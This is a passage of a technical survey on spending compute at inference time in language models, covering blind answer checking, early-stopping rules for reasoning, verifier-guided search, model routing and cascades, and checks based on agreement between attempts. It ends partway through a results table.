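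Hiding the code can also remove evidence the checker could use. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 11 models write tests after seeing either correct or incorrect code, then ran the tests on programs with known bugs. On one set of short problems, the tests found 87.4% of the bugs when the models had seen correct code and 75.0% when they had seen incorrect code. On 41 examples from real projects, the figures were 13.5% and 7.1%.

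Seeing the code helps a model write correct tests when the code is right, but a model checking faulty code doesn't get this benefit. On the short problems, 80.4% of tests were correct when the models saw the task description with correct code, a higher share than with the description alone. Only 57.1% were correct when the models saw incorrect code. Hiding the code may therefore help a checker find faults in bad programs but also lead it to reject more good ones. When most programs are already right, spoiling slightly more of them can cancel the benefit of a large rise in the catch rate, as the earlier formula for a check's gain implies.

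Huang and colleagues also found that models were less easily misled by code they had written themselves. The latitude experiment found the opposite, since Gemma was biased toward an answer only when it believed the answer was its own. The tasks and models differ too much to resolve this conflict. In programming, at least, reading faulty code seems to mislead models whoever wrote it.

### What a blind checker can't do

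Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If a model claims that 8,633 is 89 × 97, one multiplication confirms it. A checker that sees only the request to factor 8,633 has to search for the factors itself. A proof is an even clearer case, because a second proof of the same theorem doesn't show whether the first one has a gap.

Solving the problem again also doesn't show which answer is wrong if one attempt at the factorial problem gives 30 and another gives 31. The counting program would show this, and its result would be the same whether or not it appeared next to the model's answer. Hiding the answer matters more when the checker relies on judgement than when it runs a fixed calculation. But if the model writes the program, seeing the answer could affect what the program calculates.

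Hiding the answer doesn't correct false information that the checker and the model that wrote the answer both learned, so a fresh call to the same model can't replace an outside source such as an encyclopedia.

### Deciding after the answer, checking without it

A system can set the checking effort after the model answers and still keep the check blind. The component that sets the effort can use the answer and the model's confidence in it, while the checker receives only the question.

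| When effort is set | Checker sees the answer | Checker doesn't see the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | The model rereads every answer | The model writes tests before the code |
| After the answer | The model rereads only doubtful answers | A fresh call solves only doubtful questions again |

Suppose the model answers 30 with a confidence of 0.6. The gate triggers a fresh call that contains the factorial question but not the 30, the earlier reasoning or the confidence. A separate step then compares the two results and, if they differ, runs a program. For code, the gate could request new tests based only on the task description. These tests would come after the code but be as blind to it as tests written first. (Systems that search through many candidate answers can also give their verifiers separate contexts, as a later section discusses.)

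If a model checks an answer only when its confidence is low, it never checks the errors it is confident in, even if the check is done without seeing the answer. Chain-of-Verification avoids this while adapting the amount of checking to the answer. The model plans its questions from the claims in its draft, so a biography with 20 claims can get more checking than one with five, however confident the model is in either.

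## Does a fixed reasoning budget beat stopping when the model is confident?

Models that reason before answering do some of their checking as they reason, because much of the later reasoning goes over an answer they have already reached. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, measured this in five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and science problems. They cut off each chain of reasoning after every step, had the model answer from its reasoning so far, and looked for the first step at which that answer matched the final one. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step.

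A limit on reasoning is therefore partly a limit on checking, and a designer can set it before or after seeing an answer. A fixed budget, the simplest kind of committed budget, stops the model after the same number of tokens on every question. Alternatively, the designer can ask the model for provisional answers as it reasons and stop it once it seems sure of one. Like a confidence gate, this method adds effort only while confidence is low.

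The figure of 41% to 52% may overstate how many tokens were wasted. Min and colleagues identified the matching step in hindsight, and a model may drop an answer and come back to it. The final answer may also be wrong, in which case the later tokens were a check that failed.

### Stopping partway through a problem

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) show in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* how provisional answers can change during one problem. They told the model Qwen3-32B that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and asked for Allen's age in ten years. The ratio has 18 parts of 9 years each, so Allen is 99 now and will be 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens.

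At each of several checkpoints, the system does the following:

1. It copies the reasoning so far and adds a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Final answer:".
2. The model completes the copy with a provisional answer, which took four or five tokens in this case.
3. A rule decides whether to stop, based on the provisional answers so far and the model's confidence in them.
4. If the rule says to stop, the provisional answer goes to the user. If not, the model continues its original reasoning, which the copy hasn't affected.

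| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that stops when two answers in a row agree would return 99, Allen's age today, after 128 tokens. A rule that waits for three matching answers in a row would return 109, but only after 1,024 tokens. By then, generating the seven provisional answers would have used nearly as many tokens as the rule saved by stopping early.

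On one question, a model with a fixed budget of 512 tokens gets the right answer using about half the tokens of full reasoning, but with a budget of 384 it gives the wrong answer, 119. The shortest safe budget differs from question to question, which is the main argument for looking at the answers before deciding when to stop.

### Where the comparison with checking breaks down

Skipping a check at a confidence gate leaves the answer unchanged, but cutting reasoning short may return an answer the model would never have settled on. A stopping rule therefore depends on an estimate of whether the model is still finding its answer or already confirming it. In the ages problem, the model spent the first 512 tokens finding the answer and the rest confirming it.

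Further reasoning also has some of the weaknesses of rereading, because the model can still see its earlier work. Results about when to stop reasoning may therefore not apply to checks that use a program or an outside source.

### How often confident models stop too soon

Min and colleagues tested two common stopping rules by finding where each would have stopped in complete chains of reasoning. The confidence rule stops when the geometric mean probability of the provisional answer's tokens is above 0.95. The consistency rule stops after three matching answers in a row. On average across five models and five benchmarks, the answer was wrong at 44% of the confidence rule's stops and 64% of the consistency rule's.

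Full reasoning would have corrected an average of 42% of the wrong answers under the confidence rule and 55% under the consistency rule. The model would have missed the rest anyway. Multiplying these shares by the average error rates suggests that stopping early caused errors in roughly 19% of the answers under the confidence rule and 35% under the consistency rule.

The failure rates are therefore hard to interpret without the error rate of full reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the smallest DeepSeek model was wrong at 32% of its confident stops, but got only 10% of the problems wrong with full reasoning. On the science questions in GPQA, it was wrong at 38% of its confident stops and got 51% of the questions wrong with full reasoning. The model may have stopped confidently mostly on easier GPQA questions, but stopping early clearly did not cause all of the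 errors at those stops.

Min and colleagues tried confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and required between one and eight matching answers, on one model and two benchmarks. No setting was both safe and good at saving tokens.

Their own method, PUMA, also checks whether the reasoning is still progressing. A small model compares each step with the one before it, and PUMA elicits a provisional answer only when the new step seems to repeat the last. It normally stops if confidence is above 0.98 and both the answer and the confidence hold at the next repetitive step. PUMA used 26% fewer tokens than full reasoning on average, with no loss of average accuracy. Removing the repetition test lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points on the smallest DeepSeek model. The researchers compared PUMA with full reasoning and several other methods, but not with cutting every chain at the same length.

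### Comparing stopping rules at the same risk

Dong and colleagues made that comparison. Any rule can save more tokens by accepting more errors, so they held all the rules to the same limit on *lost-correct risk*:

R = P(full reasoning is right and the early answer is wrong)

Stopping early can also help, when the model has a right answer that it would have changed to a wrong one with more reasoning. Accuracy therefore falls by R minus the share of such questions, so it falls by at most R.

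R measures only the harm done by early stopping, so limiting it to 5% does not limit total errors to 5%. With full reasoning, Qwen3-32B got about 18% of questions wrong on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. None of those errors count toward R, including the ones the model made confidently.

To choose a version of each rule, Dong and colleagues used a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test. They ordered the versions from the most cautious to the most aggressive, such as from long budgets to short ones, and tested them in that order on labelled calibration questions. If a version loses k of n questions, the test computes

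p = P(Binomial(n, 0.05) ≤ k),

which is the chance of seeing so few losses if the true risk were 5%. The version passes if p is at most 0.05, and testing ends at the first failure. The system then uses the cheapest version that passed, or full reasoning if none of them is cheaper. If later questions resemble the calibration questions, there is at least a 95% chance that the chosen version's true risk is within the limit.

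Even a version with no losses needs at least 59 questions to pass the test, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. With 660 questions, a version can lose up to 23, or 3.5%, and still pass.

The fixed budgets came in steps of 128 or 256 tokens. Four other rules each used one signal: confidence, the spread of the model's token probabilities, a sudden rise in confidence, or agreement between successive answers. A learned rule combined eight features, including the number of tokens so far, the model's confidence, the stability of its answers and how often words like "wait" appeared in its reasoning. Dong and colleagues tested these rules on 15 combinations of four open models and five benchmarks, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets.

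The table shows the average percentage of tokens saved compared with full reasoning, at a risk limit of 5%. The single-signal column reports the certified version of any of the four rules that uses the fewest tokens.

| Questions and models | Combinations | Fixed budget | Single signals | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH-500 (mathematics), Qwen3 | 4 | 24.9 | 19.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K and MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | 4 | 15.5 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
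| MMLU-Pro, all four models | 4 | 29.7 | 17.9 | 22.2 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics), Qwen3-8B | 1 | 18.7 | 9.0 | 29.1 |
| GPQA, Qwen3 | 2 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| All | 15 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 22.7 |

The single-signal rules saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the strict risk limit. Confidence is sometimes high on a wrong answer that full reasoning would have corrected, so a confidence rule can meet the limit only with a high threshold, which stops reasoning early on few questions. Asking for a provisional answer at every checkpoint added only 0.8% to 7.2% to the reasoning tokens, so those extra tokens weren't the reason.

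The strict limit can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed budget still saved more in 12 of the 15 combinations when the limit was 15%. Certification also put the four single-signal rules at a disadvantage. They had to share the permitted 5% chance of certifying an unsafe version, so each faced a stricter test than the fixed budget. But even when tested alone, without this disadvantage, the rule based on agreement between answers saved less than the fixed budget in 14 combinations.

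### Why the learned rule won on mathematics and lost on MMLU-Pro

On mathematics with the two Qwen3 models, the learned rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more than the fixed budget, with accuracy 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning. The rule had to combine signals to beat the fixed budget. The best single group of features saved an average of 22.2% on these four combinations, less than the fixed budget's 24.9%.

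The learned rule has an advantage when some answers settle much later than others, because a fixed budget has to be long enough for the late ones. On GPQA, one in ten of the answers that full reasoning got right settled only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. The certified fixed budgets were therefore long and saved little, while the learned rule could stop earlier on other questions.

On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget saved 4.4 to 14.3 points more than the learned rule. This difference was consistent across the random divisions for only two of the four models. For Qwen3-8B, it also depended on the sampled reasoning, ranging across three sets of samples from a 5.2-point lead for the fixed budget to a 3.4-point lead for the learned rule.

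Dong and colleagues attribute the fixed budget's lead to questions the model gets wrong even with full reasoning, which made up 18% to 41% of MMLU-Pro but only 3% to 8% of the mathematics questions for Qwen3. Cutting reasoning short on these questions adds no risk, because the model would have missed them anyway. The fixed budget cuts every long chain, while a rule that waits for a confident, stable answer may let the model keep reasoning without success. By the paper's figures, these questions account for more than half of the lead for three of the four models, but only about 39% for Qwen3-32B, where the lead was largest.

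The learned rule's training target also matters. Dong and colleagues trained the rule to predict whether stopping is safe, meaning that either the provisional answer is right or full reasoning will be wrong anyway. When they trained the same rule to predict only whether the provisional answer was right, it fell 11.3 to 22.6 points behind the fixed budget on MMLU-Pro. The optimal deferral rule similarly depends on how much extra effort would help, not on doubt alone.

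The fixed budget's wins are consistent with Good's theorem, which is about the best possible rule. When a designer has to find a rule from limited calibration data, adding options has a drawback, because each extra family of rules makes the test stricter. Dong and colleagues tried adding a token limit to the learned rule, with six families to certify. The combined rule saved 5.5 points less on average than the better of the fixed budget and the plain learned rule.

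Certifying just those two and using the one that used less compute worked better, saving 23.7% on average. In one combination, which had only 99 calibration questions, this saved 11.6 points less than the learned rule alone. In all the others, it came within 3.6 points of the better of the two.

### Giving up on hopeless questions

If stopping only when confident wastes tokens on questions the model can't solve, a second rule could tell the model when to give up. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, use two thresholds. The system stops when confidence rises above the upper threshold, and gives up when confidence falls below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens:

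lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(ω − sB)))

Here ω is the number of tokens so far and B is the maximum. The threshold rises from about l to about u. The parameter s sets when it rises, and c sets how steeply. A model can start with low confidence, but it has to become more confident to continue.

The upper threshold's risk is the share of questions on which the system stops with a confident but wrong answer, whether or not full reasoning would have corrected it. Unlike a limit on lost-correct risk, a limit on this risk directly limits confident errors. The lower threshold's risk reflects how often the model would have reached the right answer if it had kept going. Wang and colleagues set both thresholds using labelled questions, adding a margin to account for the sample size. When they left out the margin and used only 50 questions, the actual risk often exceeded the target.

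In tests with Qwen3-8B on mixtures of competition mathematics and science questions, the upper threshold provided most of the savings when solvable questions outnumbered unsolvable ones three to one. When at least half were unsolvable, the model never reached the upper threshold on many questions and used the maximum number of tokens. Adding the lower threshold then gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. A system could pass the questions it gives up on to a stronger model or a person.

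Wang and colleagues also found that no signal was the most efficient at every level of risk. One of the signals was the number of tokens, so this applies to fixed budgets too. In Dong and colleagues' study, the choice between the fixed budget and the learned rule changed at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations as the risk limit rose from 5% to 20%.

### What a provisional answer costs

In the results so far, the server keeps the earlier reasoning in memory, so a provisional answer requires generating only a few more tokens. A developer using a commercial model through an ordinary text interface may have to resend the reasoning for each provisional answer, and again to continue reasoning afterward.

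In the ages problem, requesting an answer at every checkpoint and stopping at 768 tokens generates 796 tokens. It also sends 3,328 tokens of earlier reasoning back to the model, across six requests for answers and five to resume reasoning. If a token sent costs a quarter as much as a token generated, this adds the equivalent of 832 generated tokens, for a total of 1,628. These figures leave out the question itself. Full reasoning uses the equivalent of only 1,065 generated tokens, and a fixed budget of 512 uses 645.

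The table shows the percentage saved with Qwen3-32B at increasing prices for sending a token, each given as a fraction of the price of generating one. The learned rule prompts the model for an answer at up to 14 checkpoints.

| Price of sending a token | GSM8K, fixed budget | GSM8K, learned rule | MMLU-Pro, fixed budget | MMLU-Pro, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (server keeps the reasoning) | 33.6 | 50.6 | 33.4 | 19.2 |
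| 0.025 (discount for stored text) | 32.6 | 44.5 | 32.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 (no discount) | 23.6 | 0 | 25.5 | 0 |

On mathematics with Qwen3, the learned rule lost its advantage once the price of sending text reached between 0.026 and 0.079, depending on the model and dataset. Asking less often helps when the price is high. Cutting the checkpoints from 14 to four raised the break-even price for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K from 0.079 to 0.34. But fewer checkpoints also give the rule fewer chances to stop. When sending text was free, it saved 23.7% with two checkpoints, compared with 50.6% with all 14.

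Frequent provisional answers can use more tokens than stopping early saves, even when only generated tokens are counted. Min and colleagues tested DEER, a published method that stops when the model is confident, on GPQA with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. It used more than four times as many tokens as full reasoning.

A fixed budget also shortens the longest waits, because it cuts off the longest chains of reasoning. In a test with Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, Dong and colleagues found that 90% of responses arrived within 48 seconds under the fixed budget, 63 seconds under the learned rule and 139 seconds with full reasoning.

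### When the questions change

A certified rule is reliable only to the extent that later questions resemble the ones used to calibrate it. Dong and colleagues applied rules certified on one benchmark unchanged to another, in 44 pairings. The fixed budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% risk limit in 18 pairings. The highest risks were 50.8% for the fixed budget and 45.0% for the learned rule. Looking at provisional answers therefore gave the learned rule little protection against a change of task.

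Most failures occurred when the new task needed longer reasoning than the calibration task. With Qwen3-8B, a fixed budget certified on GSM8K lost 22.6% of the questions on MATH-500, and the learned rule lost 21.6%. The fixed budget exceeded the limit in 17 of the 22 pairings where the calibration task had the shorter reasoning, and the learned rule did so in 16. When the calibration task had the longer reasoning, the fixed budget exceeded the limit in only one pairing and the learned rule in two, but both saved much less than rules certified on the new task.

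Recertifying the rules on questions from the new task brought the average risk back within the limit in all 44 pairings. Wang and colleagues report better results without recalibration. When they moved thresholds between competition mathematics and GPQA, the risk stayed within its target. However, their lower threshold became less reliable when they moved from short reasoning to long, which fits the pattern Dong and colleagues found.

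A company running such a system might not notice that losses had risen, because the system never produces the full-reasoning answers to compare with the early ones. Dong and colleagues recommend regularly letting the model finish its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers. They recommend recalibrating if too many of the early answers are wrong where the full ones are right.

### Ten methods on the same reasoning

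*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared ten stopping methods on five open models and eight benchmarks. The study recorded one full chain of reasoning for each question and applied every method to it, so differences between methods weren't due to different chains. No method was best in every setting, and most failures came from stopping too early.

Waiting longer isn't always safer, though. Nguyen and colleagues looked at cases where one method stopped on a correct answer, and checked the answers from methods that stopped later in the same chain. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the later answers were wrong 0.8% of the time on competition mathematics and 13.3% of the time on GPQA. Some of these reversals are random variation between answers. To separate that variation from a real loss of accuracy, the researchers drew eight answers at each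 of many random stopping points. Accuracy fell between earlier and later points by an average of only 1.2 percentage points more than chance would explain.

The only fixed budget in the main results is zero, where the model answers without reasoning. On two sets of questions designed to detect false claims, Qwen3.5-4B got 52.4% right with no reasoning and 56.9% with full reasoning. Seven of the ten stopping methods, including DEER at 46.5%, did worse than no reasoning.

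The researchers also calculated how well a system would do if it always knew the shortest budget that gives a right answer. On mathematics and science questions, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy would rise from 82.4% with full reasoning to 89.4%. Because the researchers chose each budget after marking the answers, this figure counts lucky guesses as successes and probably overstates what a real stopping rule could achieve.

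### Predicting the budget from the question

A budget set in advance can also vary from question to question without any provisional answers. Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) tried this in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K. They had the model reason about each question 100 times and made it answer after every 16 tokens, up to 256, which gave them the share of right answers at 16 different lengths.

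They then trained probes to predict these shares from the network's internal state after reading the question. The best probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.742 with the actual shares. To divide a total budget among many questions, their procedure first gives each question 16 tokens. It then gives the next 16 to whichever question has the largest predicted gain in accuracy, and repeats this until the tokens run out or no question is predicted to benefit. Easy questions soon stop receiving tokens, and so do questions the model seems unlikely to answer correctly even with more tokens.

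This procedure beat giving every question the same budget when the average budget was between 16 and 96 tokens, but fell behind somewhere between 96 and 128. It did better with the actual shares than with the predicted ones, so the weakness was in the predictions. Brown and colleagues explain that with a larger budget, an equal split already gives most questions enough tokens. Moving tokens between questions then gains little, and a wrong prediction can leave a question with too few.

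Across all the versions tried, the largest gain in accuracy over equal budgets was 7.9 percentage points. But the tests used school mathematics problems with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, while Qwen3-8B averaged about 4,300 tokens on MATH-500. A later section covers models trained to announce their own budgets.

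## Where should a search spend its verifier calls?

A model can write several candidate answers instead of reasoning longer about one. In *verifier-guided search*, a verifier scores each candidate, and the system returns one that scored well. The search can also work on unfinished solutions. The model then proposes several next steps, the verifier scores them, and the model continues from the best.

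Six attempts at the factorial question might give 31 four times and 30 twice, and the verifier has to pick a 31. Each check uses computation that could have produced another attempt, so the designer has to decide how many attempts and how many checks to run.

### Splitting a budget between attempts and checks

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure the cost of a search as

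C = N × (1 + λV),

where N is the number of candidates, V is the number of checks on each, and λ is the length of a check relative to the length of a solution.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often such a search succeeds. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, which is one minus the catch rate. The verifier then accepts any given candidate with probability a = τp + f(1 − p). If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, and fails if there are none, then

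P(right) = (τp / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are right, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate.

Suppose attempts are right 30% of the time, a check takes as much compute as an attempt, and a check accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The verifier accepts a candidate if most of its checks accept it. The last two columns show how often the search returns a right answer.

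| Budget | Candidates | Checks on each | If checks err independently | If every check repeats the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 59% | 52% |
| 12 | 2 | 5 | 49% | 43% |
| 48 | 24 | 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 48 | 12 | 3 | 80% | 66% |
| 48 | 8 | 5 | 85% | 65% |

With a budget of 12 verifier calls, a search does best by checking more candidates once each. With 48, the verifier will almost certainly accept some answer, so the main danger is accepting a wrong one. Extra checks reduce that danger only if they don't make the same errors.

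A small compute budget may be better spent without a verifier. Singhi and colleagues compared checking with a majority vote among candidate answers, using Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics. Checking needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Once checking was worthwhile, the best number of candidates grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks on each as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the budget, a search should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many candidates and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

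The example is optimistic because all its questions are equally hard. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B solved mathematics problems an average of 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### False acceptances limit what search can achieve

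As the number of candidates grows, the success rate in the formula rises toward a limit of τp / a. With one check per candidate in the example, that limit is 66%, even though at least one of many attempts will almost certainly be right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) contrasts this with mathematical proofs, where a proof checker never accepts a wrong answer, so a system can keep trying until one passes. Unit tests and language-model judges accept some wrong answers, and making more attempts doesn't help tell these from right ones.

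Asking more judges doesn't always help either. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH-500. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On the science questions in GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Taking nine verdicts there cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts.

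A search that returns the highest-scoring candidate relies on the verifier's highest scores being accurate, because it can favour the wrong answers that the verifier overrates most. With one combined score, this method got 86% to 93% right on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it got 43% right, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

A verifier that guides each step can also mistakenly discard good solutions before the model finishes them. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), guided search did better than plain repeated sampling with few samples but fell behind as the number grew. In one setting, repeated sampling overtook it at four samples and led by about 20% at 32. Guided search was at a larger disadvantage on harder problems. Repeated sampling may do better because the model can finish a solution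 even if an early step would score poorly.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

The share of wrong answers a verifier catches depends on which model wrote them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' errors were easy to spot because these models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

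Tests show the same pattern. Iyengar compared the original tests for a set of programming problems with more thorough tests. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A designer who upgrades the model that writes answers therefore has to measure the verifier again. For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar found that setting a separate threshold for each model removed the difference, but a pass/fail test has no threshold to adjust.

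Problem difficulty mostly affected how often verifiers accepted right answers. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. In 39.1% of wrongful rejections on hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake. A confidence gate may raise the rate of wrongful rejections, because the answers it sends for checking probably come mostly from hard problems.

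A larger verifier, GPT-4o, was little better than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at checking answers from strong models or answers to very easy or very hard problems, and neither verifier helped much in these cases. Checking helped weaker models most. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers through GPT-4o cut the larger Gemma 2 model's lead over the smaller one from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

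### Planning the checks or reacting to verdicts

A fixed schedule sets the number of attempts and checks before the search begins. Iyengar compared simple schedules with plans fitted to a trial batch of questions with known answers. The table shows how many percentage points each approach fell short of the best plan in hindsight, when a judge's verdict took as much compute as an attempt.

| Approach | MATH-500 | GPQA |
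|---|---|---|
| One verdict on every candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine verdicts on every candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Plan fitted to a trial batch | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The fitted plan is still a committed budget. It does well because it accounts for how often the judges are wrong and how much their mistakes overlap.

Reacting to verdicts during the search helped modestly. Under the formula, once the verifier has accepted one candidate, more attempts can't improve the expected result. In simulations using measured error rates on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted candidate gave about the same success as the full plan and used 5% to 25% less of the budget. Moving the unused budget to unsolved questions raised success by an average of 0.56 percentage points. The gain was small partly because no model could solve most of the problems.

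*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) also moves effort toward unsolved questions. After a warm-up round on every question, the system makes further attempts only at the unsolved ones, and each new prompt includes answers to similar questions. In a trial on GPQA with eight attempts per question, at least one attempt was right on 87.9% of questions with these examples and 85.9% without them.

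In the main experiments, the system dropped questions by comparing the attempts with the true answers, so it had a perfect verifier. In a more realistic test, it dropped a question when more than 75% of the attempts agreed, and the method still beat the alternatives. But this rule is a confidence gate, so if most attempts repeat the same misconception, the system drops the question and can then use the wrong answer as an example for similar questions.

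The method also kept its advantage when the researchers reversed 5% of a verifier's verdicts at random. Real verifiers are a harder test, because they tend to accept the same persuasive errors repeatedly.

### Choosing a model before or after the first answer

A system with several models can choose when to call a stronger one. *Routing* picks a model from the question alone. *Cascading*, as in the earlier section on deferral, decides after a first model has answered. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, work out the best rule for each. A router picks the model with the highest value of

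estimated quality − λ × estimated cost,

where λ depends on the budget. (It isn't the λ in the search formula.) A cascade repeats this comparison after each answer, with updated estimates for stopping and for continuing.

Routing needs good estimates before the answer, while cascading works only if the estimates improve a lot once the answer is seen. If seeing the answer adds little, sending the question straight to the best model saves the computation of a first attempt. This is a concern because confidence after the answer was only slightly better than confidence before it in many of Kale's tests.

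Most cascades use a single confidence threshold. Dekoninck and colleagues show that this is the best rule only when the later models' expected cost and quality don't vary by question and the latest model's answer is always the best available. As with the deferral theorem, doubt about the first answer isn't enough to decide whether to call another model.

They also propose *cascade routing*, which can start with any model and choose any other after each answer. The table gives the average score over a range of budgets on SWE-Bench software problems and on a mix of mathematics and programming questions.

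| Strategy | Software problems, ten models | Mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of models, ignoring the question | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| Routing | 40.5 | 58.2 |
| Cascade with a threshold | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Best cascade | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Cascade routing | 54.1 | 58.2 |

On the software problems, the system could run the true tests on each finished answer, so deciding after seeing the answer helped a great deal. The threshold cascade still did badly because the tests gave only a pass or a fail. It could either accept every answer or keep calling models until one passed, even when none of them could solve the problem. On the mixed questions, the system had access to the name of the benchmark each question came from and to models that specialised in mathematics or programming, so it could make good choices before seeing any answers.

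In both cases, the system had unusually good information. When it used estimates based on the models' token probabilities instead, cascade routing beat the other strategies by at most 1.2 points.

### Calling the larger verifier only when the smaller one is unsure

Liu and He (2026), in *ConfSpec*, use a confidence threshold to decide which model judges each step of a chain of reasoning. The aim is to get the accuracy of a large model in less time:

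1. A small model drafts the next five steps.
2. The large model writes its own version of each step. It writes all five at the same time, which is faster than writing them in order.
3. The small model compares each pair and judges whether the two steps mean the same thing.
4. If the small model gives its verdict a probability of at least 0.9, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the large model decides.
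5. The system keeps the drafted steps up to the first rejection. If it rejects the very first one, the large model writes the next step.

The gate reduces only the number of verdicts the large model gives. The large model still writes a version of every step the system keeps, so ConfSpec saves time rather than large-model tokens.

The table shows results for DeepSeek models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, averaged over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Speed is relative to the large model working alone, which got 82.0% right.

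| Who judges the steps | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model always | 60.9% | 2.17 |
| Gate at 0.80 | 72.6% | 1.83 |
| Gate at 0.90 | 81.5% | 1.68 |
| Gate at 0.95 | 81.7% | 1.56 |
| Large model always | 81.8% | 1.42 |

The gate at 0.9 cut the running time by about 15% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points compared with having the large model judge every step. With Qwen3 models, ConfSpec was 1.30 times as fast as the large model alone and got 86.2% right, compared with the large model's 86.3%.

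Liu and He don't report how many of the steps accepted without the large model's verdict were wrong. The closest figures come from their comparison of the two models' verdicts on MATH-500. When the small model's confidence was at least 0.9, the verdicts differed 19% of the time for DeepSeek and 13% for Qwen3. These rates combine acceptances and rejections, and the large model's verdicts may be wrong too.

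The published figures for Qwen3 also can't all be right. If 85% of the small model's verdicts were confident and 87% of those matched the large model's, then at least 74% of all verdicts matched, but the published share is only 71%.

Final accuracy can stay high despite many wrong verdicts. A wrong rejection wastes time but doesn't add an error to the reasoning. A wrong acceptance may also do no harm if the drafted step is valid in a different way or a later step corrects it. But on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 cut accuracy from 68.8% to 49.4%. Liu and He warn that the small model's confidence may be less reliable with other models and tasks.

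### Checking what every attempt agrees on

Disagreement among attempts can also trigger a check, but this misses errors that all the attempts share. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these errors are. Claude Opus 4.8 made ten attempts at each of 434 tasks in banking, consulting and law, and the researchers compared 1,692 specific claims across the attempts. All ten attempts agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of the agreed values were wrong. On the 775 disputed claims, the most common value was wrong 53% of the time, although at least one attempt had the right value for 74% of these claims.

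Suppose a system takes the most common value for every claim and checks only the disputed ones. By these figures, about 43% of its errors would be in claims it never checks. Disputed claims are still the better targets, because they are more often wrong and usually come with a correct alternative.

VeriHarness checks both kinds of claim, using the same model that made the attempts. A *resolver* looks for evidence to settle disputed claims. A *challenger*, working in a separate context, tries to refute the claims that all the attempts agree on and looks for requirements they all missed. In a third context, the model reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and revises it.

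In the paper's example, two attempts take a company's revenue from a draft report and give 100 million dollars, while a third uses the final report and gives 120 million dollars. The resolver finds that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is the right figure. The challenger checks the source and finds that the revenue is in euros, so all three attempts had the wrong currency.

The researchers tested the system on five benchmarks in which agents produce reports, spreadsheets, code and other files. The table gives the average scores.

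| Version | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
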